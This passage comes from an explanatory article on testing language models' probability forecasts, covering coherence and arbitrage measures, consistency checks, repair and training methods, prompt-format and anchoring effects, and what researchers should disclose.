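Andrews and Sarkar applied the full test to 100 stock-days, choosing two stocks at random on each of 50 trading days between August and December 2025. The prompt gave a stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name. They divided returns by their recent standard deviation and sorted them into four bins with edges at −1, 0 and 1. They then asked about the 14 events these bins can form, excluding the impossible and certain events, and put each question in a separate conversation.

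GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the lowest average arbitrage profit of the 15 models, at 0.002. Its profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. The prompt asked for four decimal places, so rounding could explain at most 0.00005 of the profit. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, at 0.199, so making its answers coherent would typically require changing some of them by about 20 percentage points. The comparison also included Claude, GPT-5.6 and Gemini models.

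The models differed much less in accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Average scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Most of each score is unavoidable. If daily returns followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a forecaster who knew this would still score about 0.205 on these 14 events. Luck in the outcomes also makes Brier scores noisy, while arbitrage profit doesn't depend on outcomes. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in arbitrage profit and only 32 in Brier score.

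The two rankings were nevertheless similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This correlation is across models, so it may largely reflect general ability. It doesn't show that making a particular model more coherent would make it more accurate. Some models also had training data from after the test period, which could have improved their Brier scores.

### Two stocks, several days and distant years

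Questions about combinations of events raised the profit further. Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B the returns of two stocks and asked the 14 questions about each stock. They then added 16 questions about pairs of bins, such as how likely both stocks were to fall by more than one standard deviation. The added questions increased the average profit by 0.0024, which is more than the model's average profit in the single-stock test. Profits also rose when the questions linked returns on different days.

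Some increase is expected, since extra questions can never lower the profit. The researchers therefore also compared sets of eight questions, each covering the four bins for stock A and four combinations with stock B. In the "linked" sets, the four combinations shared one of A's bins and covered all of B's, so their probabilities had to add up to that bin's probability. In the "dispersed" sets, each combination used a different bin of A, so its probability only had to be no higher than that bin's. Average profits were 0.0010 higher for the linked sets than for the dispersed sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar test with two days instead of two stocks.

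This could happen even if the model reasons equally well about linked events, because an exact sum is easier to violate than an upper limit. A forecaster who made equally large random errors on every question would also do worse on the linked sets. Either way, a researcher who needs a joint distribution, say of inflation and unemployment, is likely to find more contradictions in it than in answers about each variable separately.

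The test doesn't require knowing the outcomes, so it also works for the distant future. Andrews and Sarkar asked about a stock's return on a single trading day 2, 5 or 10 years ahead, assuming the stock was still listed. Average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, more than three times the average for next-day returns, but they differed little between 2 and 10 years. The prompts for these distant dates were longer and included the condition that the stock was still listed, so the wording may account for some of the increase.

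### An early finding and a possible mechanism

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that early models made errors similar to people's. They asked two GPT and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics and society. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

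- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)
- P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B)

The first sum has two positive and two negative terms, and its average was close to zero. The second has an extra positive term, and its average was positive. Sums with two extra positive terms were further from zero. Larger models had smaller errors, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgement. A person who holds a coherent probability θ for an event draws N imagined cases from it and combines the result with a prior belief centred on 50%. If β is the strength of that prior, the average answer is

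(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

Suppose N is 10 and β is 1. True beliefs of 30% for A, 20% for "B but not A" and 50% for "A or B" become stated probabilities of 33.3%, 25% and 50%. The beliefs are coherent, but the first two stated probabilities add up to 58.3% instead of 50%. The formula has the same form as the one for unequal bins and equal shares, except that it always pulls answers towards one half, because each question has only two possible answers.

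For a continuous quantity, a distortion like this would pass several of the simple checks. The probabilities of an event and its complement would still add up to 100%, and the CDF would still rise. But if the researcher asked about each bin separately, with N = 10 and β = 1, the probabilities would total 117% for four bins and 167% for ten. To detect the problem, the researcher therefore has to add up the separately stated probabilities of the bins or compare the probability of a range with the total for its parts.

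The data don't show whether this mechanism is right. A rival theory, in which random errors corrupt the imagined cases, predicts the same pattern, and a respondent who answered 50% to everything would also produce it. The pull towards 50% also can't explain every error. In Andrews and Sarkar's example, the two parts add up to less than the whole, but the Bayesian Sampler predicts that on average they will add up to more.

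### Consistency checks for forecasters

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether coherence could serve as a proxy for accuracy when outcomes are years away. They built groups of related yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and news articles, and applied ten checks. One check requires the probabilities of an event and its complement to sum to 1. Another requires that if one event implies a second, the second is at least as likely, which is the rule that keeps a CDF from decreasing. A third requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B).

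Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage measure uses a different betting market, in which small probabilities matter more. The probabilities of an event and its complement should add up to 100%. Answers of 50% and 60% miss that total by 10 points, and so do answers of 89% and 1%. Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives 0.05 for both pairs, while Paleka and colleagues' measure gives 0.010 for the first and 0.057 for the second. Paleka and colleagues' measure is therefore more useful for someone who cares about the tails of a distribution, where the difference between 1% and 11% is large.

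OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, often failed these checks. A result counts as a failure here if it is at least as bad as the 50% and 60% pair. The model failed the complement check on 58% of market-based groups and 52% of news-based ones, and the implication check on 27% of market-based groups and 18% of news-based ones.

Across the models, violations of the conditional-probability check had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with Brier scores on the two sets of questions, so less consistent models tended to be less accurate. The complement check was much less reliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. A forecaster who always answers 50% passes the complement check but fails the conditional one, which would require a 25% probability that both events happen. The study tested only a few models, which are now old, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply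 do better on both measures. They also released 3,000 groups of related questions about events up to 2028, so that researchers can compare models before the answers are known.

### Averaging over unknown causes

A forecast often depends on something else that is uncertain. Under the law of total probability, the probability of inflation above 4%, for example, should equal the average of its probabilities with and without an oil shock, weighted by how likely each case is. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven recent models obey this law when they must infer the unknown cause from evidence.

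In one item, several newspapers reported on whether a textile factory would close, and the prompt described their past accuracy. One question asked for the probability of closure. Others asked how likely it was that a particular newspaper was careful, and how likely closure was if that newspaper was careful or careless. Each question was asked in a separate conversation. The correct probability that the newspaper was careful was 25.8%, and the correct probability of closure was 11.4% if it was careful and 37.4% if it was careless. The weighted average is 0.258 × 11.4 + 0.742 × 37.4, or 30.7%, which should match the answer to the first question.

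Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the weighted average in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. He also asked some questions in three wordings to see which gaps persisted across wordings.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
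| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

The persistent gap gives more weight to large errors, so it can exceed the average gap. On the probability scale, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but most of GLM's gap varied with the wording, so averaging several answers should reduce it more than it would reduce Gemini's.

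Simple checks, such as whether probabilities add up to 100%, would have missed these problems. In the typical case, every model's probabilities for the possible causes summed to within 2 points of 100%. Longer reasoning did not help. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, and when rewording a question led a model to reason for longer, its gap was no smaller.

Large gaps were a useful warning sign because, within each model, they tended to occur with larger errors (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). Part of this correlation is mathematically necessary, because if the direct answer and the weighted average are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. The gap doesn't show which one. On the items with the largest gaps, the weighted average was closer to the truth than the direct answer in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku.

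### A badly reported belief, or no single belief?

A model that gives incoherent answers may still have coherent beliefs. As Matta and colleagues note, a contradiction shows only that the model's beliefs are incoherent, that its answers don't report them faithfully, or both. The Bayesian Sampler keeps the assumption of coherent beliefs but drops the assumption of faithful reporting.

The contradiction in the stock data example may be a simpler kind of reporting error. The prompt contained 60 past returns, and the three answers, 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167, equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60 to four decimal places. The model probably counted the returns in each range and miscounted at least once. Andrews and Sarkar also found that including the counts for the four bins in the prompt lowered the average profit, which would fit this explanation. If the model did miscount, the contradiction is an arithmetic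 error and is weak evidence about the model's forecast.

Dragonevskiy suggests a reason why a model might have no single belief about a claim. Suppose half the writers in the training data assert the claim and half deny it, and each group tends to write in its own style. A model that predicts text perfectly will then give the claim a probability of, say, 60% after a question in one style and 40% after the same question in the other. Both answers are correct predictions about the text, so more data would not remove the difference. But the person asking chose the style, so it is no evidence about whether the claim is true. In Dragonevskiy's tests on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a bettor's typical profit was almost zero when all the questions had the same format. The profit averaged 0.064 when the bettor could trade between a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English.

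Matta and colleagues propose testing the second assumption separately. If a measure of confidence stays the same under rewording but still breaks the rules of probability, the problem is more likely to be in the beliefs. This test was hard to apply to their own results. They measured confidence by how often the Qwen model gave the same answer in 16 attempts. On 31% of two-step questions, the model was less confident after being told the answer to the first step, which should only have made the question easier. But this measure also changed by 16 points on average when they reworded a question, so it failed the test of faithful reporting. The model's stated confidence broke the rule on only 4.9% of questions, mainly because it was almost always near 100%.

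Even someone who only needs usable probabilities has to know the cause of the contradictions, because it determines the remedy. Averaging repeated answers removes random errors, though it would have done little for GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the same answer in all five attempts 95% of the time. If every answer is biased towards 50%, a researcher can estimate the bias and correct for it. But Potash's results suggest that no single correction would work for all models, since on the same items Gemini's direct answers tended to be lower than its weighted averages, while DeepSeek's tended to be higher. If the belief itself depends on the context, there is no single hidden distribution to recover, and any correction is a compromise between several.

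### Moving to the nearest coherent distribution

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that under any continuous proper scoring rule, for every incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set with a better total score whatever happens. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, extended this result to some scoring rules that are not continuous. If a set of probabilities is already coherent, no other set scores better whatever happens.

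For the Brier score, the better set is the coherent one with the smallest sum of squared changes. In the proof, each possible outcome is a point whose coordinates are 1 for the events that happen and 0 for the others. The coherent sets of answers are the weighted averages of these points, and together they form a convex shape. Moving a set of answers from outside the shape to the nearest point on it brings the answers closer to every point in the shape, including the outcome that occurs, so the Brier score improves.

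In the stock example, the nearest coherent answers are 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056. If the return falls between −1 and 0, using these answers reduces the total squared error over the three events from 0.5405 to 0.5401. The improvement of 0.0004 is tiny, and it is the same for every outcome.

If the arbitrage profit is d, the researcher can make the answers coherent by changing each one by at most d, so the guaranteed improvement in the average Brier score from this repair is at most d². That limit is 0.000004 for a profit of 0.002 and 0.0025 for a profit of 0.05, compared with a typical score of 0.2. The actual improvement may be larger, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

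The guarantee also covers only the total score. In the example, repair lowers the probability for the wide range, so the score for that range is worse whenever the outcome falls inside it. Someone who cares about just one of the questions may therefore end up with a worse forecast. Repair also doesn't recover hidden beliefs. In the Bayesian Sampler example, the underlying beliefs were 30%, 20% and 50%, but the nearest coherent answers are 30.6%, 22.2% and 52.8%.

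Experiments with repairing contradictory answers have had mixed results. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generates related questions, asks GPT-4o-mini all of them and adjusts the answers to agree. Its forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate. Dragonevskiy repaired a small Qwen model's answers to factual questions. The share of correct answers rose from 53% to 61% when the repair reconciled statements with their negations, but fell by about 3 points when it reconciled two phrasings of the same question.

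### Fitting a model to the stated constraints

The nearest coherent answers cover only the events in the questions. Xia, Lu and Eisner (2024), in *Let's Think Var-by-Var*, build a complete distribution instead. For a question such as the price of an Airbnb listing with at least two beds in Newark, GPT-4o-mini first lists relevant variables, such as location, rating and number of beds. It then chooses pairs of variables that affect each other and states probabilities for them, with prices divided into ranges. Software looks for the joint distribution p that minimises

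−H(p) + Σᵢ wᵢ(bᵢ − pᵢ)²,

where bᵢ is a stated probability, pᵢ is the corresponding probability under p, and wᵢ is the weight on that constraint. H(p) is the entropy, which is higher when the distribution is more even. The second term keeps the distribution close to the model's answers even when they conflict, and the entropy term fills in whatever they leave open without adding unnecessary structure.

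The fitted distributions were coherent and about as accurate as direct answers. Xia and colleagues measured how far each was from the real data using total variation distance, where 0 is a perfect match. On their main questions, the average distance was 0.203 with the fitted model and 0.204 with direct answers for Airbnb listings, 0.163 and 0.166 for a survey of people's values, and 0.099 and 0.094 for a survey of how Americans spend their time. The researchers think the questions were too easy, since the model could already answer them directly. The method should help more when a model can handle the parts of a problem but can't combine them.

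### Training models to be coherent

Repair leaves the model unchanged, so the next user gets the same contradictions. Andrews proposes adding the arbitrage profit to the training objective as a penalty. This penalty requires no outcomes or human ratings, and a computer can generate as many sets of related events as needed. He recommends giving the model a fixed role within each set, since a cautious banker and an optimistic trader needn't agree, and including several wordings of each question. But coherence alone is a poor goal, because a model could reach an arbitrage profit of zero by being certain of the same absurd outcome every time. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise argue for training on both consistency and an ordinary measure of correctness, to rule out such trivial solutions.

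In Dragonevskiy's experiments, training a model to give coherent probabilities sometimes damaged its reasoning. He trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on factual questions, with a penalty for arbitrage between statements and their negations and between formats. Its median incoherence on negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but in two of four runs its accuracy on simple reasoning questions fell to chance. Some of the failed models gave everything a probability near 50%, while others gave extreme answers that were consistent with one another but factually wrong.

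Adding a Brier score on questions with known answers mostly solved this. Median incoherence fell to 0.0015 over ten runs, and 85% of factual answers were correct, compared with 83% for models trained without the penalty. With the same settings, however, one of four runs on a 7-billion-parameter model still ended with accuracy close to guessing. All these questions had true-or-false answers, and no comparable experiment has trained a model on bins or percentiles. Training on real outcomes may also improve coherence. Andrews cites 2025 work by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on forecasting results reduced violations of Paleka and colleagues' checks, even though the training didn't target those checks.

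## Testing how wording and grouping of questions change the answers

A language model can give different distributions for inflation when two prompts contain the same evidence but present it differently. To measure this effect, a format test changes one feature of the prompt, such as its wording or the number of questions in it, and compares the resulting difference with the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt.

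### Designing a format test

All versions of a question must ask for the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires variants to share the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method, so that only the wording differs. A researcher testing the answer format keeps the rest of that list fixed. A test of an added sentence also needs a control, since any extra text might change the answer. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) tested a warning that many curves fit a few data points, and used as a control a warning that colour, texture and smell can matter when discussing food.

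Suppose a researcher wants to know whether grouping questions changes a model's probability that inflation will be at most 3%, and whether grouping protects the answer from an irrelevant remark. Four versions are enough:

| Version | Questions | Remark about a phone battery |
|---|---|---|
| A | In separate conversations | No |
| B | In separate conversations | Yes |
| C | All in one prompt | No |
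| D | All in one prompt | Yes |

The researcher runs each version 10 times for each of 40 countries and makes three comparisons:

- B − A is the effect of the remark on separate questions.
- C − A is the effect of grouping.
- (D − C) − (B − A) is how much grouping changes the effect of the remark.

Comparing only A with D would mix these effects. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) uses the same kind of design to separate the effect of a prompt's layout from that of its wording.

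Subtracting within each country removes the large differences between countries. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise compares models question by question. Suppose answers from identical runs have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The difference between two averages of 10 runs then has a standard deviation of √(16/10 + 16/10), or 1.8 points, from run-to-run variation alone. Suppose also that the 40 values of C − A average 0.5 points and have a standard deviation of 5. The standard error of the average is 5/√40, or 0.8 points, so there is no clear overall shift. But run-to-run variation accounts for only 3.2 of the variance of 25. The other 21.8 implies that grouping moves a typical country's answer by nearly 5 points, up in some countries and down in others, even though the average shows no clear shift.

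To estimate how much wording matters in general, a researcher can sample many wordings. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) compares the spread across 10 runs of one prompt with the spread across 30 wordings. With one run per wording, the spread across wordings may include ordinary run-to-run variation, so it is safest to treat it as an upper limit on the effect of wording, as *Brittlebench* (2026) does with a similar estimate.

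### Small additions to a prompt

Andrews and Sarkar also tested many variants of their stock-return prompt on GPT-OSS-120B, using the same 14 next-day events. The original prompt's average arbitrage profit was 0.002.

| Change | Effect on average profit |
|---|---|
| Add the number of past returns in each bin | Lower |
| Tell the model to count the returns in each bin, then adjust by judgement | Much higher |
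| Add the company's name | Higher |
| Add the company's name and a news headline | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | Lower |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Average up to five runs | Slightly lower |
| Add one of seven irrelevant notes | Higher for at least six, by up to about ten times |

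Supplying the counts reduced the contradictions, but telling the model to count increased them. This fits the earlier suspicion that some contradictions come from counting errors, because the model had to count the 60 returns afresh in each conversation. The prescribed procedure also ended with an adjustment by judgement, which could differ between the 14 questions. A prompt that supplied the counts and also prescribed the procedure would show whether the counting or the adjustment caused the increase.

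A headline may be useful evidence, but the model has to apply it consistently in 14 conversations without access to its other answers. Adding the headline could therefore make the forecasts both more accurate and less coherent.

The profit from averaged answers can never exceed the average profit from the separate runs. Averaging made little difference here because 95% of the answers didn't vary between runs.

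Some effects came from prompt details that few researchers would think to test. Answers about the next day were more coherent when the prompt told the model to consider the next three days rather than two. Showing a second stock's returns raised the profit even on questions about only the first.

In the seven notes, the supposed requester of the forecast said they had drunk coffee, had 10% of their savings in the company, were scared, loved gambling, felt optimistic, had a phone battery at 70%, or had a gut feeling that "the probability is around 70%". The gut-feeling and optimism notes raised the profit most. Andrews and Sarkar also list every other note except the gambling one as significant. Optimism might be weak evidence about the stock, but the answers should still be coherent.

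Very small shifts in the answers can have effects of this size. Suppose the gut-feeling note moves every answer 5% of the way towards 70%, so p becomes 0.95p + 0.035. No answer changes by more than 3.5 percentage points, but the probabilities of the four bins now add up to 0.95 + 4 × 0.035, or 109%. A bettor who sells a quarter of a ticket on each bin makes a guaranteed profit of 0.0225, about ten times the original average. This mechanism can't explain the effect of the coffee note, which contains no number.

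### Irrelevant numbers

Psychologists call the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate anchoring. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested it on continuous quantities with 50 factual questions. Each prompt gave a number and asked whether the answer was higher or lower. The number was either 1.5 times the truth or the truth divided by 1.5, and the prompt attributed it to a random-number generator. The anchoring index is

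ln(estimate after high number / estimate after low number) / ln(high number / low number).

It is 0 if the model ignores the numbers and 1 if its estimates move in full proportion to them.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an index of about 0.95. Its estimates were typically 2.15 times as high after the high number as after the low one. GPT-OSS-120B had an index of 0.04, which means its estimates differed by about 3%. That difference is close to the 5% pull in the betting example, so an anchoring effect that looks negligible in single estimates might still produce clear contradictions between them.

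Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one helped Qwen3, reducing its index to 0.34, but hurt GPT-OSS, raising its index to 0.20. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had low indices with single estimates. However, screening showed that GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer many of the questions, and a random number may have little effect on an answer that a model can recall. This protection doesn't extend to forecasts, such as next year's inflation, because the model has no answer to recall.

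Other experiments find anchoring. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), changing the total of two dice mentioned before a shoplifting case changed the average sentence implied by a model's answers. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that more reasoning did not reduce anchoring in seven models. Telling them to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring slightly on all five questions, but the reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). More runs would not have helped much, because the test had only five questions.

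These experiments measured single estimates. For a distribution, a researcher should check the outer percentiles as well as the median, because an anchor could lengthen one tail without moving the median. Numbers in an example answer can be anchors too, so it is worth running the prompt with different examples.

### One question at a time or all together

Researchers can ask related questions in separate conversations, list them in one prompt, or ask them in turn with the earlier answers still visible, as in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026). Grouping the questions tends to make the answers more consistent with each other. Jhang asked models how likely it was that a described person had trait A, trait B, both, or at least one. Having both traits can't be more likely than having B. The average of P(both) − P(B) was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points lower when the four questions shared a prompt,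 for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. This doesn't prove that fewer answers broke the rule, because the average would also fall if P(both) dropped further below P(B) in answers that already followed it.

Lei and Cooper studied the same choice for continuous values. They showed models two points on a curve, said whether it was bell-shaped or S-shaped, and asked for its height at other locations. The models gave these heights either one per conversation or all at once, without written reasoning. The researchers compared six models, collecting 50 runs per condition at a temperature of 1. They measured the distance between sets of answers with optimal transport, which finds the smallest average change that turns one set into the other.

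Values given in a single reply formed more consistent curves than values requested separately, because the model had its earlier answers in context. But the joint values fit the data less well. A smaller share of them could lie on a curve of the stated type that passed through the two given points, probably because an early error carried over into later values. Separate answers still formed recognisable curves, even though the model never had them in context together, so some of their consistency came from a stable default guess about the shape.

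Grouping the questions also weakened the effects of both warnings. When the questions were asked separately, the warning that two points don't determine a curve changed the answers substantially and spread them out most where the data constrained them least. The warning about food had little effect. Grouping might therefore make forecasts less sensitive to irrelevant remarks, but also to useful reminders about uncertainty.

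Statements about the curve's shape acted like assumptions. Naming the correct type of curve improved the fit, and naming a wrong type made it worse. Saying only that the curve was "nonlinear" hardly changed the fit but could change the model's confidence. A phrase such as "inflation usually returns to target" could affect a forecast in a similar way, so it should be treated as evidence in a format test and kept the same in every version. The order of the evidence should also stay fixed, because models shown the same 20 points in different orders could make different predictions.

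Separate questions have another limitation when the aim is a joint distribution. The variance of a sum is

Var(Y₁ + Y₂) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₂) + 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₂),

and separate answers about Y₁ and Y₂ don't reveal the covariance. Suppose inflation in each of two years has a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard deviation of the two-year average is 0.71 if the years are independent and 0.95 if their correlation is 0.8. The researcher has to ask about the two years jointly or assume a correlation.

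*LEAP*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), splits up the evidence instead of the questions. A model reads one item of evidence at a time and estimates what it implies, and a formula combines these estimates with a starting distribution. For continuous quantities, a normalised version of the CRPS improved for all five models tested, from 0.541 to 0.020 for GPT-5.4-mini but only from 0.259 to 0.258 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The starting distribution explains some of the benefit. In a separate comparison using a composite score, adding it to an ordinary prompt closed about 30% of the gap between that prompt and the full method.

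### A better forecast or only better arithmetic

When GPT-OSS-120B was given all 14 events, it could set four bin probabilities and calculate the rest by addition. The answers would then be coherent even if they fitted the evidence less well, as Lei and Cooper's joint answers did.

To find out whether grouping questions makes the forecast more accurate, a researcher needs three sets of probabilities: answers to questions asked separately, those same answers adjusted to the nearest coherent distribution, and answers to questions asked together. The adjustment corrects the arithmetic without asking the model anything new. If the joint answers are closer to the truth than the adjusted ones, grouping has improved the forecast. If they are equally close, grouping has probably only made the probabilities coherent.

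This test is slow with real outcomes because it needs many of them. Suppose the true probability is 30%, and one format gives 30% while another gives 35%. The first format's expected Brier score is only 0.0025 better, but the difference between the two scores on a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.046. It would take about 1,300 independent outcomes for the expected advantage to equal two standard errors.

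Simulations avoid most of this noise. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) run a simulated city, strategy game or epidemic partway and describe its state in a report. They then continue the simulation from that point 1,000 times with different random seeds. These runs give the probability of any event with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, and a full distribution for any numerical quantity. A forecast of 35% for an event with a 30% probability then has a known penalty of 0.0025.

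In the city simulation, each prompt contains 50 yes-or-no questions or 20 questions about percentiles. Asking the same questions one at a time would test whether grouping them changes the answers. The format does seem to matter here, since Lee and colleagues report that how much models overestimate rare events depends on details of the elicitation.

The closest existing test, by Jhang, had less informative results. It compared joint and separate formats for three options, exactly one of which had to be true. After the probabilities were rescaled to sum to 100%, the formats' average errors differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. No format reliably changed how often the model gave the right option the highest probability.

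### Hearsay, and one estimate or five

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) measured how event probabilities change when a prompt presents the same information as a fact or as something a person said. A typical problem might describe wet ground and people with umbrellas, ask how likely it is that it has rained, and then mention a water festival nearby. The added sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The main experiments covered 15 model set-ups, with 120 or 240 pairs of situations and claims for each. Each pair had one sentence that should raise the probability and one that should lower it.

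With a single estimate and the factual wording, the probabilities moved in the expected direction by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points. The hearsay wording reduced the movement in 13 of the 15 set-ups, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. Part of the reduction came from answers that moved in the wrong direction, which rose from 9.2% to 11.7% of answers for GPT-6.1 Sol. Giving less weight to hearsay may be reasonable, and the problems have no correct probabilities, so the study can't show which wording led to better answers.

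Jhang also asked for five probabilities with weights and used their weighted average. This made answers of at most 5% or at least 95% less common in every set-up, but often made the model less responsive to new information. For OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, the share of such extreme answers fell from 42% to 5%, while the average movement in its answers fell from 20.0 to 6.3 points. GPT-6.1 Sol's average movement fell less, from 25.3 to 22.8 points.

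Asking a model to weight its estimates can change the estimates themselves, regardless of how the researcher combines them. Jhang tested four models on probability problems with known answers. Their average error was 5.1 percentage points when asked for a single estimate, 7.8 when asked for several unweighted estimates, and 10.5 when asked for weighted ones. Ignoring the weights in the weighted replies changed the error by only 0.05 points. Asking for the arithmetic step by step reduced the error to 0.8 points.

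These results apply directly to one point on a CDF, because "inflation will be at most 3%" is an event, but they don't show how a whole distribution changes. Compared with a stated fact, hearsay about energy prices might move the median less, leave the distribution wider, or both. A single threshold can't distinguish these effects, but questions at several thresholds or percentiles could.

The loss of extreme answers needs particular care because probabilities near 0 and 100% are expected in the tails. Suppose a model puts 2% below one threshold and 2% above another, and the five-estimate format raises both figures to 6%. The probability between the thresholds then falls from 96% to 88%. If the distribution is normal, its standard deviation rises by about a third, although the evidence hasn't changed.

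Run-to-run variation also depends on the task. GPT-OSS-120B almost always repeated its answers about stock returns, but in Jhang's experiment its measured movement differed by 5.9 points on average between identical runs. The two studies accessed the model differently, so researchers should remeasure this variation for each new setup.

### Studies that found little effect

Several studies have found that changing the prompt makes little difference to accuracy. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) found negligible effects overall in two experiments, although one prompt designed by an expert forecaster made the forecasts worse. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested prompting models to compare the case with similar studies and, separately, to consider a mixture of scenarios. Neither prompt improved accuracy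 consistently across models. OpenEstimate compared protocols and also found no important difference.

These findings are compatible with the large effects on coherence, because an average can hide shifts in opposite directions and accuracy scores are too noisy to show small changes. The studies also tested prompts meant to help, while many of Andrews and Sarkar's variants added distractions. The evidence suggests that better prompt wording is unlikely to improve a model's forecasts much, although careless wording can change a particular distribution.

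Promising results from small tests also may not replicate. In an exploratory experiment by Jhang, Qwen3-8B's average error on probability problems was 21.4 percentage points when it answered on a scale from 0 to 13 and 32.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. In a later preregistered test with four models, errors were instead 6.8 to 8.2 points higher on the 0 to 13 scale.

### What to disclose

Someone who publishes a distribution from a language model should report:

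- **The prompt.** This means the full text, including opening instructions, example answers and the evidence in the order shown.
- **The model.** The version, provider, date, temperature and reasoning setting can all matter. In one of Jhang's experiments, requests to GPT-OSS-120B could switch between two providers without a record, so nobody can confirm that every answer came from the same version.
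- **The grouping.** Readers need to know which questions shared a prompt or a conversation, and which earlier answers the model could see.
- **The runs.** The report should give their number, their spread and the rule for combining them.
- **Failed requests.** Andrews and Sarkar, for example, report that they had to repeat 4,114 of 345,500 requests to GPT-OSS-120B, mostly because of usage limits and provider errors.
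- **Later changes.** These include rescaling, curve fitting and coherence repairs, together with the original answers.
- **Other formats.** The report should include every version tried, and say whether the researcher chose the final one before seeing the outcomes.

A report of a single figure might read: "The 90th percentile was 3.9%. Ten runs gave values from 3.8 to 4.0%, and the averages for three other wordings ranged from 3.5 to 4.6%." More runs of the original prompt would make its average more precise but not narrow the range across wordings. Averaging over more wordings would reduce the influence of wording, but not of the chosen model or temperature. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* recommends reporting results for other choices of these settings alongside the main estimate.

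## Testing whether the distribution widens when the evidence is volatile

Unlike a format test, where the evidence stays fixed and the model's distribution shouldn't change, a volatility test involves changing the evidence and checking that the distribution responds. If a stock's past returns swing twice as widely, the model's distribution for next month's return should normally be wider. How much wider depends on the question and on what the forecaster already knows, so a researcher has to work out the right response before testing a model.

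### When a distribution should widen

Suppose someone weighs an object 25 times on a laboratory scale whose errors follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation of 10 mg. If they had no idea of the weight beforehand, their uncertainty about it now has a standard deviation of 10/√25, or 2 mg. Readings that happen to scatter by 15 mg don't change this, because the person already knows how large the errors tend to be. In general, if the errors have standard deviation σ and the person's starting distribution for the weight has standard deviation τ, the variance after n readings is

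1/(1/τ² + n/σ²).

The formula includes the number of readings but not their values.

If nobody knows how accurate the scale is, the scatter of the readings is evidence about it. Readings with a standard deviation of 15 mg now imply an uncertainty of about 3 mg, and readings with a standard deviation of 5 mg imply about 1 mg. *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance* (2026) gives an example in which the variance of the mean is the noise variance divided by n + κ₀, where κ₀ is the number of observations the starting distribution is worth, so a higher estimate of the noise widens the distribution for the mean. The same applies to most economic forecasts, since nobody knows the future volatility of inflation or a share price.

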